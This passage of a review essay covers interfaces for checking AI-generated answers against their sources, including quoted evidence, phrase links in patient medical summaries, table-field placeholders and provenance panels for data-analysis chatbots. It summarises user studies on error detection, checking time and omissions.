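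Worledge and colleagues also measured citation precision, the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. It was between 95% and 100% for the five kinds of answer built from the same extracts, and significantly lower for the two systems that found citations after writing the answer. Choosing the evidence before writing seems to prevent many irrelevant citations.

Annotators checked quoted sentences fastest. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took about three times as long. The comparison between quotation and paraphrase resembles the one between highlighted and written maze paths. Free summaries also contained more unsupported sentences, which take longer to judge, but checking times rose even when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences.

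These times are per sentence. Quoted answers were a little under twice as long as entailed ones, so a reader who checks a whole answer may lose some of the time that quotations save.

Annotators found freer answers more useful, and the paper reports that rated usefulness increased by about 200% from extracts to the freest summaries. Ratings ran from 1 to 3, so a 200% increase would require the average to rise from the lowest possible score to the highest, and the figure may instead mean that ratings doubled.

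An example shows why quotations score lower. The question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer was easier to check, but it consisted of four quotations about the films and their directors and left the reader to draw the conclusion. The entailed answer began with "No" and named an Argentine and a British director.

Quotations also had the fewest precision failures, with three among 1,383 sampled citations, all of them quotations taken out of context. One answer about Indian constitutional law quoted the words "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a web page. On that page, the words were one of the statements in a multiple-choice question that asked students which were correct. String matching would accept this quotation, and a reader who saw only the answer would have no sign of the problem.

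### How well current models quote

Recent models can usually copy a passage exactly, but their quotations often leave out part of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 222 medical questions and the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. They told the models to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Another language model then judged whether the quotations fully supported each sentence. The table shows the results for six of the models.

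| Model | Sentences with a quotation that matches the source | Sentences fully supported by their quotations | Sentences fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

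In one sentence, Claude Opus 5 recommended counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The accompanying quotation supported the dose and purpose but not the starting week. To check the week, a reader would have to search the guideline, which quotations are meant to make unnecessary. A hurried reader might see the drug and dose in the quotation and accept the whole sentence.

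The last column shows that most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had read, so the models usually quoted too little rather than inventing claims. This was partly due to sentence length, as quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's sentences under 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 or more. Telling the models to support every point in a sentence helped most of them, though a gap remained.

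The judging model agreed well with two of the paper's authors on a sample of 70 cases. The researchers generated the questions from the guidelines, so there was always evidence to quote, and results could be worse on everyday questions.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, found larger differences in exact quotation among six models answering questions from veterinary practice. The share of excerpts that matched the cited lines exactly ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most mismatches were harmless formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. About 20% of GPT-5.4's excerpts failed the exact match, often because of ellipses, but fewer than 1% were fabricated, compared with more than 14% of Mistral Small 4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the mismatches into these categories and was right in 89% of the cases researchers checked by hand.

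A strict matcher would therefore wrongly flag many of GPT-5.4's quotations, while a loose one might miss some of Mistral's fabrications. Neither would detect that the aspirin quotation omits the starting week.

Language models are also unreliable at judging whether a passage supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect when a legal citation points to the wrong page of the right court case. In the basic setup, 11 models caught between 37% and 61% of these errors. They tended to accept a page on the same subject without checking that it supported the specific claim. Most of the altered examples included a verbatim quotation from the original page, so string matching against the substituted page should catch many of the errors that the models missed.

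### Quoted passages in current products

Some products avoid misquotation by having software copy the passage. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes one such feature, which developers can build into their own applications. The software first divides each document into sentences. As Claude writes its answer, it marks which sentences support each part. The software then turns those marks into the quoted text and its location, which is a page range for PDFs and a character range for plain text. Anthropic states that these citations cannot point to a document or location that the developer did not supply, and that in its tests they were more complete and precise than citations produced by prompting alone.

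The software normally quotes whole sentences, so an answer cannot drop the words "does not believe that" from the start of a sentence. The multiple-choice error could still occur, because the instruction that reveals the context may be in a different sentence. Developers can also divide documents themselves, and pieces smaller than a sentence would bring back the risk of cutting a sentence short. The feature cannot cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, and it does not guarantee a citation for every claim.

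Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM* describes a similar arrangement in NotebookLM, an assistant that answers questions about documents the user uploads. Hovering over a citation shows the full quoted text, and clicking it opens the source at that passage so the reader can check the context. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains that if a source is very short, the citation refers to the whole document and shows no quoted passage.

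NotebookLM users have to take an extra step to see the quotation. This may matter, since the students Ouyang and Narechania observed seldom hovered over references. Printing the quotation in the answer removes that step but makes the answer longer for everyone, including people who don't intend to check it.

### Tests with readers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many errors readers catch when quotations are their only aid. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not test this. *To Believe or Not To Believe* measured error detection, but its readers saw passages that a search program had retrieved as supporting information, not quotations in the answer.

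*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of quoted evidence. Its interface splits a sentence of an AI answer into separate claims and shows source excerpts that support or contradict each one. The reader can open an excerpt in the original paper, with an AI-written explanation beside it, or follow the excerpt's citations to other papers.

Fifteen students, most of them working on doctorates, did one ten-minute task with this interface and another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers and linked to passages in them. After each task, they rewrote a claim from the AI answer to reflect the evidence, without looking back at it. A grader who didn't know which interface they had used scored the rewritten claims for factual correctness. The average score was 4.13 with the new interface and 3.07 with the chatbot. Claims rewritten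 after using the new interface also described the evidence more specifically.

The students therefore seem to have understood the evidence better, but the excerpts may not be the only reason. The interface also sorted the evidence for and against each claim, which one participant said made it easier to see both sides. The researchers planted no false claims, and the time was fixed at ten minutes, so the experiment could not show whether anyone checked faster.

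## Medical summaries linked phrase by phrase to the record beside them

An interface can also leave the source's words where they are and highlight them when the reader points at a claim. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes an interface like this for patients reading their medical notes. Some countries require clinics to let patients read these notes, but doctors write them in shorthand. In the paper's main example, an AI summary describes an examination as mostly normal, with an abnormal heart sound. The note records that sound, a murmur, as "II/VI SEM at apex radiating to axilla", which a patient could not find by searching for the summary's words.

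### Two panels and links in both directions

The summary appears on one side of the screen and the note on the other. Light blue marks the linked phrases in the summary. When the reader hovers over one, it and the matching passage in the note turn a deeper blue.

The links also work in reverse. Hovering over a passage in the note highlights the phrase in the summary that restates it, so a patient can use the summary to understand the note. These reverse links are hidden until the reader hovers, to avoid cluttering the note, but holding down the Option key shows them all at once.

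GPT-4 created the summary and the links in three steps, each with its own prompt. The first prompt was an instruction to write a short, jargon-free summary that covered what a non-expert would need. The second was to split the summary into the smallest possible claims, and it included examples in which the claims covered nearly all the text. The third was to match each claim to a passage in the note.

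The model searches for evidence only after writing the summary. Worledge and colleagues found that citations added this way were often poor, but the task is easier here because the model searches a single note of about 300 words.

### How errors and wrong links appear

A reader can spot an error in the summary when the false phrase has no link, because the model found no matching passage, or when it links to a passage that contradicts it. In one of the paper's examples, the summary stated that the doctor had requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the linked passage described the patient's high blood pressure as stable and did not mention tests for it.

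A contradicting passage is more useful than a missing link because it also gives the reader the correct version. A missing link is easier to overlook, and a reader who notices it still has to search the whole note to find out whether anything supports the claim. The paper does not report how often each occurred.

Kambhamettu and colleagues asked doctors training in clinical informatics to check 159 links from summaries of 10 notes. The doctors judged 129 links (81%) completely correct. Another 18 (11%) slightly shifted the meaning, such as "sore throat and cough" linked to "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation that often, but not always, causes both symptoms. The remaining 12 (8%) were wrong.

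Most of the wrong links were attached to false phrases in the summary, which no passage could have supported. Such a link can still help a reader catch the error if it leads to the passage that contradicts the phrase. Other wrong links led to only part of the evidence, such as one of two relevant sentences, which might make a reader reject a true claim.

The most dangerous kind of wrong link connects a false claim to an unrelated passage. A reader who sees the passage highlighted may take that as proof without reading it. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that wrong links could make people overestimate a summary's accuracy, but they did not test how often this happens.

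Even a correct link can start or stop in the wrong place. In the illustration with the heart murmur, the highlighted passage begins with "rubs", the last item in a list of abnormal sounds that the doctor did *not* hear ("without gallops, rubs"). By itself, the highlight suggests that the patient had a rub. The side-by-side view helps because the word "without" is visible just before the highlight.

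Experts can correct the summaries and links before patients see them, but this took 10 to 25 minutes for a typical 150-word summary and 300-word note. Most people could read both texts in about two minutes, though without an expert's understanding. That much expert time is hard to justify for a note that only one patient and a few relatives will read.

### The experiment with patients

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the interface with 21 people over video calls. Sixteen came from a university's patient and family advisory council, and the median age was 60. One person did not finish, which left 20 for the analysis.

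Each participant answered eight questions about notes from patients with coronary artery disease. Four were about notes whose summaries contained errors, and four were about notes whose summaries experts had verified. GPT-4 had made the errors itself, and none were added for the experiment. Some contradicted the note, while others were extrapolations, which went beyond the note but could still be true. When medical residents reviewed 34 such summaries, they found fabrications in three and extrapolations in three, so errors were much rarer in general than in the half of the experiment that used summaries with errors.

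Participants had the links for half of the questions in each part, and equal numbers of people answered each question with and without them. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant ticked all the right ones and no others. A person guessing at random would be correct about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

| Summaries | Correct answers without links | Correct answers with links | Minutes per question without links | Minutes per question with links |
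|---|---|---|---|---|
| With errors | 12.5% | 70% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Verified by experts | 75% | 90% | about 2.1 | about 1.0 |

The times in the second row are calculated from the averages for all eight questions, which were 2.5 minutes without links and 1.4 with them. Participants were significantly faster with links on both kinds of summary. The difference in correct answers was significant only for the summaries with errors.

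People with and without links did not differ detectably in their confidence or in how difficult they found the questions, even though people without links got seven out of eight answers wrong on summaries with errors. In the Theta experiment, by contrast, clickable sources raised confidence even when the answer was wrong.

The gain in correct answers is also far larger than the effect of Theta's sources, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by 10 percentage points. One likely reason is that Theta's sources were whole web pages, and most participants never opened one. Here, participants only had to move the mouse to highlight a passage in a short note.

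### How far the result can be trusted

The percentages for summaries with errors correspond to 28 correct answers out of 40 with links and 5 out of 40 without. The significance test treats these 80 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them. This matters little here, because even if each person's two answers with the same interface carried only as much information as one, the chi-squared statistic would still be about 13.6 (down from 27.3), well above the 3.84 needed for significance.

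The small number of questions is a bigger concern. Only four involved errors, and ten people answered each of those with links and ten without. One or two questions that happened to suit the links could account for much of the gap, and the paper does not give results for individual questions.

The researchers also deliberately made these questions tricky by requiring participants to notice and resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note. This helps explain why people did so badly without links, and it left plenty of room for improvement.

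More importantly, people knew from the questions where to look. Someone asked about blood pressure tests will hover over the phrase about them and see the contradiction, but a patient reading at home gets no such hint. The experiment therefore shows that links help people find and compare the evidence for a claim they are already examining, but not that they would pick out the doubtful claim themselves.

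A wrong answer in this experiment also doesn't always mean the person believed the error, since some may have spotted it and then missed one of the correct options. Even with verified summaries, a quarter of participants' answers were wrong when they had no links. The experiment did not measure a false rejection rate either, and participants knew that experts had checked the verified summaries, so they had little reason to doubt them.

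The design also includes side-by-side panels, and the paper does not describe the layout people used without the links. If that layout was different, the panels may explain some of the benefit.

At the end of the session, participants spent about five to ten minutes reading one of their own medical notes with the interface. Six began with the summary and followed links to the details, and three of them tried every link. Five began with the note and used the links to clarify it. Only two used the links in both directions, mainly to check whether the summary was accurate. One participant found an error in the note itself. Three found the links less useful where the summary and the note used nearly the same words, presumably because those passages are easy to find without help.

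### Linking whole sentences for clinicians

Other medical interfaces link whole sentences. *MAPLE* (2026), which provides medical summaries with phrase-level evidence, points out that readers can trace a claim through a link to a document or sentence but still have to scan the linked text.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a prototype for clinicians who are meeting a patient for the first time and have years of notes to review. Clicking any sentence in the AI summary opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the best-matching sentence and highlights it. The summary has no citation marks.

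To find the match, a program turns each sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. It then compares the summary sentence, a, with each sentence in the note, b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The program links to the sentence with the highest score and classifies the summary sentence as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70. The researchers chose that threshold after clinicians reviewed the matches, but they did not validate it statistically.

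"Verified" is too strong a word for this, because two sentences can be similar without one supporting the other. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, give the example of a summary that described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe". Two sentences that differ only in that word would probably score well above 0.70, so the incorrect sentence would be labelled "verified", although a clinician who clicked on it would see the mistake.

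The prototype also lacks one of the signals in Traceable Text, a claim without a link, because every sentence opens some passage even when the best score is below 0.70. It also highlights only one source sentence, even when the summary combines several. In *LCDS* (2025), a system for writing hospital discharge summaries, GPT-4o lists all the source sentences that support each summary sentence, and a click highlights them together. Parambath and colleagues preferred a single highlight for simplicity, and their participants found it sufficient.

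The participants were 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they tried the prototype on two fictional patient records in half-hour video sessions, choosing which sentences to inspect. On average they gave it 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and one said it "saves a lot of time".

However, the study measured only usability. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure checking time, accuracy or the detection of unsupported claims. One of them works for the company Abstractive Health.

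Impressions of saved time can be wrong. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) timed eight physicians as they used real records to answer 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients. For half of the patients, the physicians also had an AI summary, with references to the original notes listed at the bottom. Seven physicians expected the summaries to save them time. On average, they took 9.5 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.3 without, and 87% of their answers were correct with it and 88% without. Neither difference was significant, though a study this small could miss a modest time saving. The physicians asked for references that open on hovering, because they had to scroll to the bottom of the summary to see each one.

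Faster access to evidence may save little time when the reader has to check every statement. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports that paired each section of text with a chart. They found the relevant information easily and changed only about 8% of the text, but the review took as long as before because they were responsible for everything in the reports.

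### Seeded errors and clinicians

At least one recent study has tested clinicians with seeded errors, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined seeded errors with evidence links. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors, and the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that only one physician sent no faulty replies.

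Physicians fixed only about a quarter to a third of the errors, even though the messages were short and in their own field, which leaves a lot of room for a better interface. Repeating the experiment with links in half of the drafts would show whether links help when nobody points out the doubtful claim.

In studies of real AI drafts, physicians caught some errors and missed others. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents at NYU Langone edited AI-written hospital summaries less than physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in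 the AI-written ones. The residents may have edited those summaries less because they checked them less.

### What the summary leaves out

Links from a summary to its source help only with claims that are in the summary. Suppose a record contains 30 facts a doctor needs, and the summary includes 20 of them, all correct and correctly linked. The doctor can open all 20 links and find no problem, because the 10 missing facts have no links in the summary.

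Kahl and colleagues found that omissions were the most common problem in practice. Ten physicians tried an AI tool built into their hospital's record system and commented on 147 of its summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and false information five times. One summary left out the patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the summarised notes. Checking every link in a summary would not reveal such an omission.

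The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) of notes and summary combined. This limit probably caused some of the omissions. The counts include only the problems that physicians noticed and mentioned.

Newer systems still leave out details. TechTarget reports that 11 hospital doctors at Stanford used summaries with citations, written by a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to epocrates, physicians rated 88 of 100 summaries as posing no potential for harm, but missing details remained the main concern. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven products that write notes from recorded consultations, and the errors they found were also mostly omissions.

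Some omissions are harmless, since a summary has to leave things out. The emergency department study found six omissions in its 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft.

Links could even make important omissions harder to find. A doctor who jumps between linked passages may miss the transplant assessment, which they would come across if they read the whole record. Kambhamettu and colleagues note that an index into a text can discourage people from reading all of it.

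The physicians in the heart failure study seemed aware of the problem. They relied on the summary alone for 83% of their answers about past heart procedures, but for only 28% of those about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that confirming something in a summary is easier than trusting that something missing from it is also missing from the record.

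The reverse links in Traceable Text offer a partial remedy. When the reader holds down the Option key, passages with no link from the summary stay unhighlighted. A reader can scan these in a 300-word note, but not in a record with hundreds of notes, where most of the unhighlighted text would be irrelevant. The experiment did not test whether patients could find omissions this way, though two participants noticed passages in their notes that they wanted to understand but that the summary did not cover.

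Researchers disagree about whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Kahl and colleagues say they are, as does *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, because a reader has to recognise what is absent. But the physicians tested by Biro and colleagues caught both at about the same rate. That experiment used only four faulty drafts, so it could easily have missed a difference. Physicians may also know from training what a reply to a patient should include, but not that a particular patient is being assessed for a transplant.

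Software can search for omissions by working from the source to the summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations from which they had removed one fact. They first asked a language model to score each note for accuracy and completeness, and combined eight scores. This flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete notes, a d-prime of only about 0.1.

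They then had the model list the facts in the consultation transcript and check whether each one was in the note. With a single prompt for both steps, the model flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete ones. With separate steps, it flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. D-prime was about 1.2 for both versions, although the model also had more room to reason than in the first test.

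The version with separate steps lists each missing fact with the transcript quotation it came from, so an interface could show the reader what is missing and link it to the source. But both versions missed most of the omissions, especially when a fact was missing from its proper place in the note but appeared under another heading.

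## Figures linked to the data and calculations behind them

When the source is a table, a link can lead to a single cell, and software can copy the figure from that cell into the answer. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a system that does both. The model names a data field wherever it would otherwise have written a figure or a name, so it picks the evidence as it writes, whereas in Traceable Text GPT-4 wrote the summary first and looked for the evidence afterwards.

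### From a table to a finished sentence

Many of the researchers' tests used summaries of basketball games. One game, which they included in their prompts to show the model what to do, had these fields among its data (with shortened names):

| | city | name | points | rebounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **home** | Orlando | Magic | 92 | 44 |
| **visitor** | Miami | Heat | 99 | 33 |

The prompt told the model to write a placeholder in double braces, instead of the value itself, whenever it could. Slightly shortened, the first sentence of the example looks like this:

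```
The {{visitor.city}} {{visitor.name}} took down the {{home.city}}
{{home.name}} {{visitor.points}}-{{home.points}} on Saturday night
at the Amway Center in {{home.city}}.
```

A parser, an ordinary program with no language model in it, then replaces each placeholder with the value of that field:

> The Miami Heat took down the Orlando Magic 99-92 on Saturday night at the Amway Center in Orlando.

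The interface highlights the words and figures that came from placeholders. Hovering over "99" shows a label with the field's name and highlights the matching cell in the table beside the text.

Writing with placeholders can make the model's task harder. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked two models 32 questions about company finances, such as which of two companies had the larger market value. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer to 94% of the questions in ordinary prose but only 66% with placeholders. In one failure, it referred to all the right figures but named the wrong one as the highest, probably because its sentence contained field names instead of numbers. GPT-4's rate fell less, from 94% to 88%.

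The researchers also tried having GPT-4 write an ordinary answer first and then rewrite it with placeholders. This brought the share of acceptable answers back up to 91%, but the model wrote about twice as much text. Both models date from 2023, so the drop in acceptable answers may be smaller with current ones.

### Which errors remain possible

The model never writes the score, so it can't turn 99 into 97, but it can still choose the wrong field. If it swapped the two points fields, the sentence would give the score as 92-99, with both numbers copied correctly. A reader would probably notice that the winners had the lower score.

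Other references to the wrong field leave no such clue. In a practice example from the researchers' user study, a summary credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. The 38 came from the table, but it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Nothing in the sentence looked odd, and hovering over the number revealed the mistake. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article from the researchers' own department, MIT EECS, acknowledges that a person checking the text may not notice when the model cites an incorrect variable.

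SymGen also gives no guarantee about the words between the placeholders. In the Miami example, "took down", "Saturday night" and "at the Amway Center" have no links. The text then describes a seven-point win, a good run in the fourth quarter and Dwyane Wade's absence with a hamstring injury. The data support the first two, since Miami led 68–67 after three quarters and won the fourth 31–25, but without a link, a reader has to find the quarter scores and add them up. The game statistics do not cover injuries.

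MIT EECS says the missing highlights are useful because they show readers which phrases still need checking. But they are a weak signal, because most connecting words in a summary have no highlight, and many of those words make no claim. The reader has to work out which ones matter.

In another design, the model writes the number and software checks it afterwards. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes such a protocol, developed at the World Bank. The model tags each number with a reference to an entry in the data, such as the Philippines' 5.7% economic growth in 2024. The program that displays the answer compares the number with that entry and marks it as verified only if they match. A stated policy defines what counts as a match, so "6%" passes if the policy allows rounding to whole numbers. Numbers without a tag get no mark, and readers should treat them as unverified.

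This check catches miscopied values but, like SymGen, does not catch the choice of a wrong entry. If the model wrote that growth was 5.7% in 2023 but tagged the entry for 2024, the number would match that entry and receive the mark. Solatorio also warns that readers may take the marks as a guarantee of the whole answer, when they cover only the numbers.

Newer models rarely miscopy figures, so taking a figure from the wrong field becomes a relatively more important error. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had three models each write 150 explanations of credit card recommendations from the data behind them. A program checked whether every number a model declared in support of its claims appeared somewhere in the data. GPT-4o mini failed this check 388 times, sometimes only because it wrote 2400.0 instead of 2400.00, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never failed it.

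Yet all three models often cited the wrong type of evidence for a claim, each making between 885 and 985 such errors. Gupta's rules are strict about which type each claim must cite, so many of those claims may still have read well. The number check would pass a correct number taken from the wrong part of the data.

### Accurate links, faster readers

Three of SymGen's developers checked whether the links in 20 game summaries pointed to the right data fields. They judged 99.77% of the links correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. For comparison, a program searched ordinary summaries for every value in the data and linked each match to that value's field. Only 35.40% of those links were correct for GPT-3.5's summaries and 46.10% for GPT-4's.

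Text matching does so badly because many fields share a value. In the Miami game, Orlando had 44 rebounds, and Miami's Luol Deng made 44% of his shots. A program that matches only the number would link "44 rebounds" to Deng's shooting as well. The data for each game contain more than 600 fields on average, so these matches are common.

The accuracy figure covers only the links the model made, so a summary with ten correct links and twenty unlinked claims would score 100%. Text matching is also easy to beat. The researchers did not measure link accuracy for the version in which GPT-4 writes first and adds placeholders later.

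The researchers then asked 60 people to check game summaries against the table. After three practice rounds, each person judged four summaries, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, which the researchers seeded by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by no more than two. They timed how long each participant took to decide whether the whole summary was consistent with the data.

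| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per summary | 2.50 | 1.98 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease of deciding (1–5, higher is easier) | 3.63 | 4.14 |

The links cut checking time by about 20%, or half a minute, and made participants slightly more confident in their results. But participants were equally likely to identify errors with and without the links.

The study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Sixty people each judged two summaries with each version, and half of the summaries contained errors, so there were only about 60 chances per version to catch an error. If people caught 80% of errors with both versions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. In Lijo's model of checking, cutting search time by 20% also cuts missed errors by 20%. People who miss 20% of errors would then miss 16%, a difference far too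 small for this study to detect.

Links in Traceable Text helped patients answer far more questions correctly, probably for two reasons that don't apply here. Patients had to find evidence in medical shorthand, whereas people can search a clearly labeled table without links, only more slowly. The patients' questions also pointed them to the doubtful claim. Here, people had to check a whole summary, and a link helped only once they hovered over the right number.

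Because the study seeded errors only in linked figures, it did not test whether readers who learn to rely on the highlighted figures pay less attention to the unlinked prose around them. If more than 99% of links are correct, most errors in everyday use would probably be in that prose.

### Links for comparisons and calculations

Some of those unlinked words express claims that software could compute. "Took down", for instance, is true if the visitors' points exceed the home team's. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes a formula for a phrase such as "better than", "largest" or "does not further improve". The formula runs in Fluid, a programming language that tracks which data each result depends on, so hovering over the phrase highlights those data. If the data change, the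 wording can change with them, for example from "does not further improve" to "further improves".

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote a correct formula for 74.9% of phrases from scientific papers when the prompt included the expected wording or value, and for 57.1% when it did not. It did best on phrases about highest and lowest values (97%) and much worse on those about differences between two values (20%) and rankings (0%).

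A formula can also give the right value from the wrong data. In one test, the model needed the running time of a system called LSTM but took it from the row for LSTM2. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they changed the data and the result no longer fitted. A reader who hovered over the figure could also have caught it, because the LSTM2 row would light up, but only by reading the row's label carefully. The researchers did not test the tool with readers.

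A single cell is not enough evidence when an answer depends on several steps of analysis. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for records of website visits. In the paper's example, a product manager asks a chatbot where international shoppers using mobile phones run into trouble. The chatbot replies that in South Africa the main loss is between adding an item to the cart and starting checkout, where 31.30% of users abandon their sessions.

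The manager can't tell from the answer whether the figure is a share of all South African mobile visitors or only of those who had put something in the cart. Chatbots often offer the code behind such an answer, but the relevant steps may be scattered through the code, and this manager does not program.

In the new system, the model does the analysis by calling ready-made functions that build a reference table. Rows define groups of visits, columns define calculations, and filters narrow the groups down. Each cell stores the steps that produced it as well as the results, and every result has an identifier. For the manager's question, the steps are:

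1. Keep only visits from mobile devices.
2. Keep only visits from South Africa.
3. Count how many visits reached each stage, from viewing a page to adding an item to the cart, checking out and buying. The cart stage has 67.3% of visits and the checkout stage has 36%.
4. Subtract: 67.3% − 36% = 31.3%.

The model then writes its answer and puts a citation tag around each claim. The tag around "31.30%" contains the identifiers of the two results with a minus sign between them. When the manager hovers over the figure, a panel shows the filters and the stages, highlights the two percentages and displays the subtraction.

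The panel shows that 31.3% is a share of all South African mobile visits. Among visits in which someone had added an item, about 47% (31.3/67.3) were abandoned before checkout. The chatbot's figure is correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of visits with an added item.

Unlike SymGen, this system has the model write the figure itself inside the tag, so the model can miscopy it. Readers can check for this by opening the panel and comparing the figure with the calculated result shown there. Tags can also enclose words, such as "a substantial proportion", and link them to the percentage they describe.

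Law and colleagues built a second version for checking claims that someone has already written. It marks correct claims in blue and incorrect ones in red. If the manager wrote that 10% of South African mobile users had added an item to the cart, the "10%" would turn red, and the panel would highlight the calculated 67.3% in red too.

### Citations, code or nothing

The researchers tested the two versions in separate online experiments, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In each experiment, 30 people saw only the statements, 30 saw them with code and its output, and 30 saw them with citations and their panels. Participants then rated the chatbot's overall reliability on a similar scale.

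All ten statements in the first experiment were true. In the second, four were false.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1: true claims | Experiment 1: reliability | Experiment 2: true claims | Experiment 2: false claims | Experiment 2: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Code | 2.44 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| Citations | 2.55 | 2.60 | 2.79 | −2.17 | 0.77 |

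In the first experiment, citations raised the perceived accuracy of true claims from 0.93 to 2.55. Code raised it to 2.44, not significantly different from citations, even though 17 of the 30 people who saw code had little or no programming experience. But people who saw citations reported understanding the chatbot's steps better (2.40, compared with 1.47 for code and 1.00 for statements only).

The higher ratings were justified, since every claim was true. But with no false claims to reject, the experiment can't show whether people checked the evidence or were just reassured by seeing it.

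The second experiment can better separate these possibilities. People who saw only the statements couldn't usefully tell true claims from false ones, and rated the false ones higher. True claims averaged 2.37 points higher than false ones when people saw code and 4.96 points higher when they saw citations, out of a maximum possible gap of 6.

Much of that last gap may have come from the red marks. For the citation group, every false claim was marked red in both the statement and the panel, and no true claim was. The researchers had set these marks themselves, so participants in effect had a perfect checker. They could have ignored the calculations, rated every blue claim +3 and every red one −3, and been right each time. A real checker would miss some errors and mark some true claims as false, and neither experiment measured how often the prototype does so.

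No group saw citations without red marks, or red marks without the calculations, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Unmarked citations might have helped with some errors more than others. Two of the false claims misstated a calculated value. A reader could catch one of them by comparing the claim that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia with the calculated figure of 1,844 times.

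The other two false claims came from a missing filter. One was that email brought in roughly 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70, but the 45% was for all ages. To catch this without a red mark, the reader would have to notice that the panel had no step for selecting an age group, which is probably harder.

The code group's results are the better evidence of what people can do without marks. They averaged 0.03 for false claims, well below the 1.63 of people who saw only the statements, so the code seems to have helped some of them find errors. Their search was also harder than the citation group's, because they saw all the code for the ten statements at once and had to find the relevant part.

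Participants in the citation group already had the panel in view. In everyday use, readers would have to hover over each claim to see the panel, and many people in the citation experiments never opened a source. The red marks would be visible in the text without hovering.

Trust in the chatbot as a whole changed in a different direction from trust in its true claims. When some claims were red, people with citations rated the chatbot less reliable than people with code did (0.77 compared with 1.80). The lower rating is more reasonable, because the chatbot was wrong four times out of ten.

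The ratings do not measure how often participants detected errors. An average near zero, like the code group's rating of false claims, could mean that most people were unsure, or that half confidently accepted the claims and half confidently rejected them. Law and colleagues point out that they measured perceived accuracy, not decisions, and that someone who recognises a false claim may not know how to correct it. In the email example, the panel showed a calculation for visitors of all ages, so even a participant who understood the error could not learn from the panel how many visitors aged 45 to 70 had come through email.

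## Full document, retrieved passages or an AI explanation: a direct comparison

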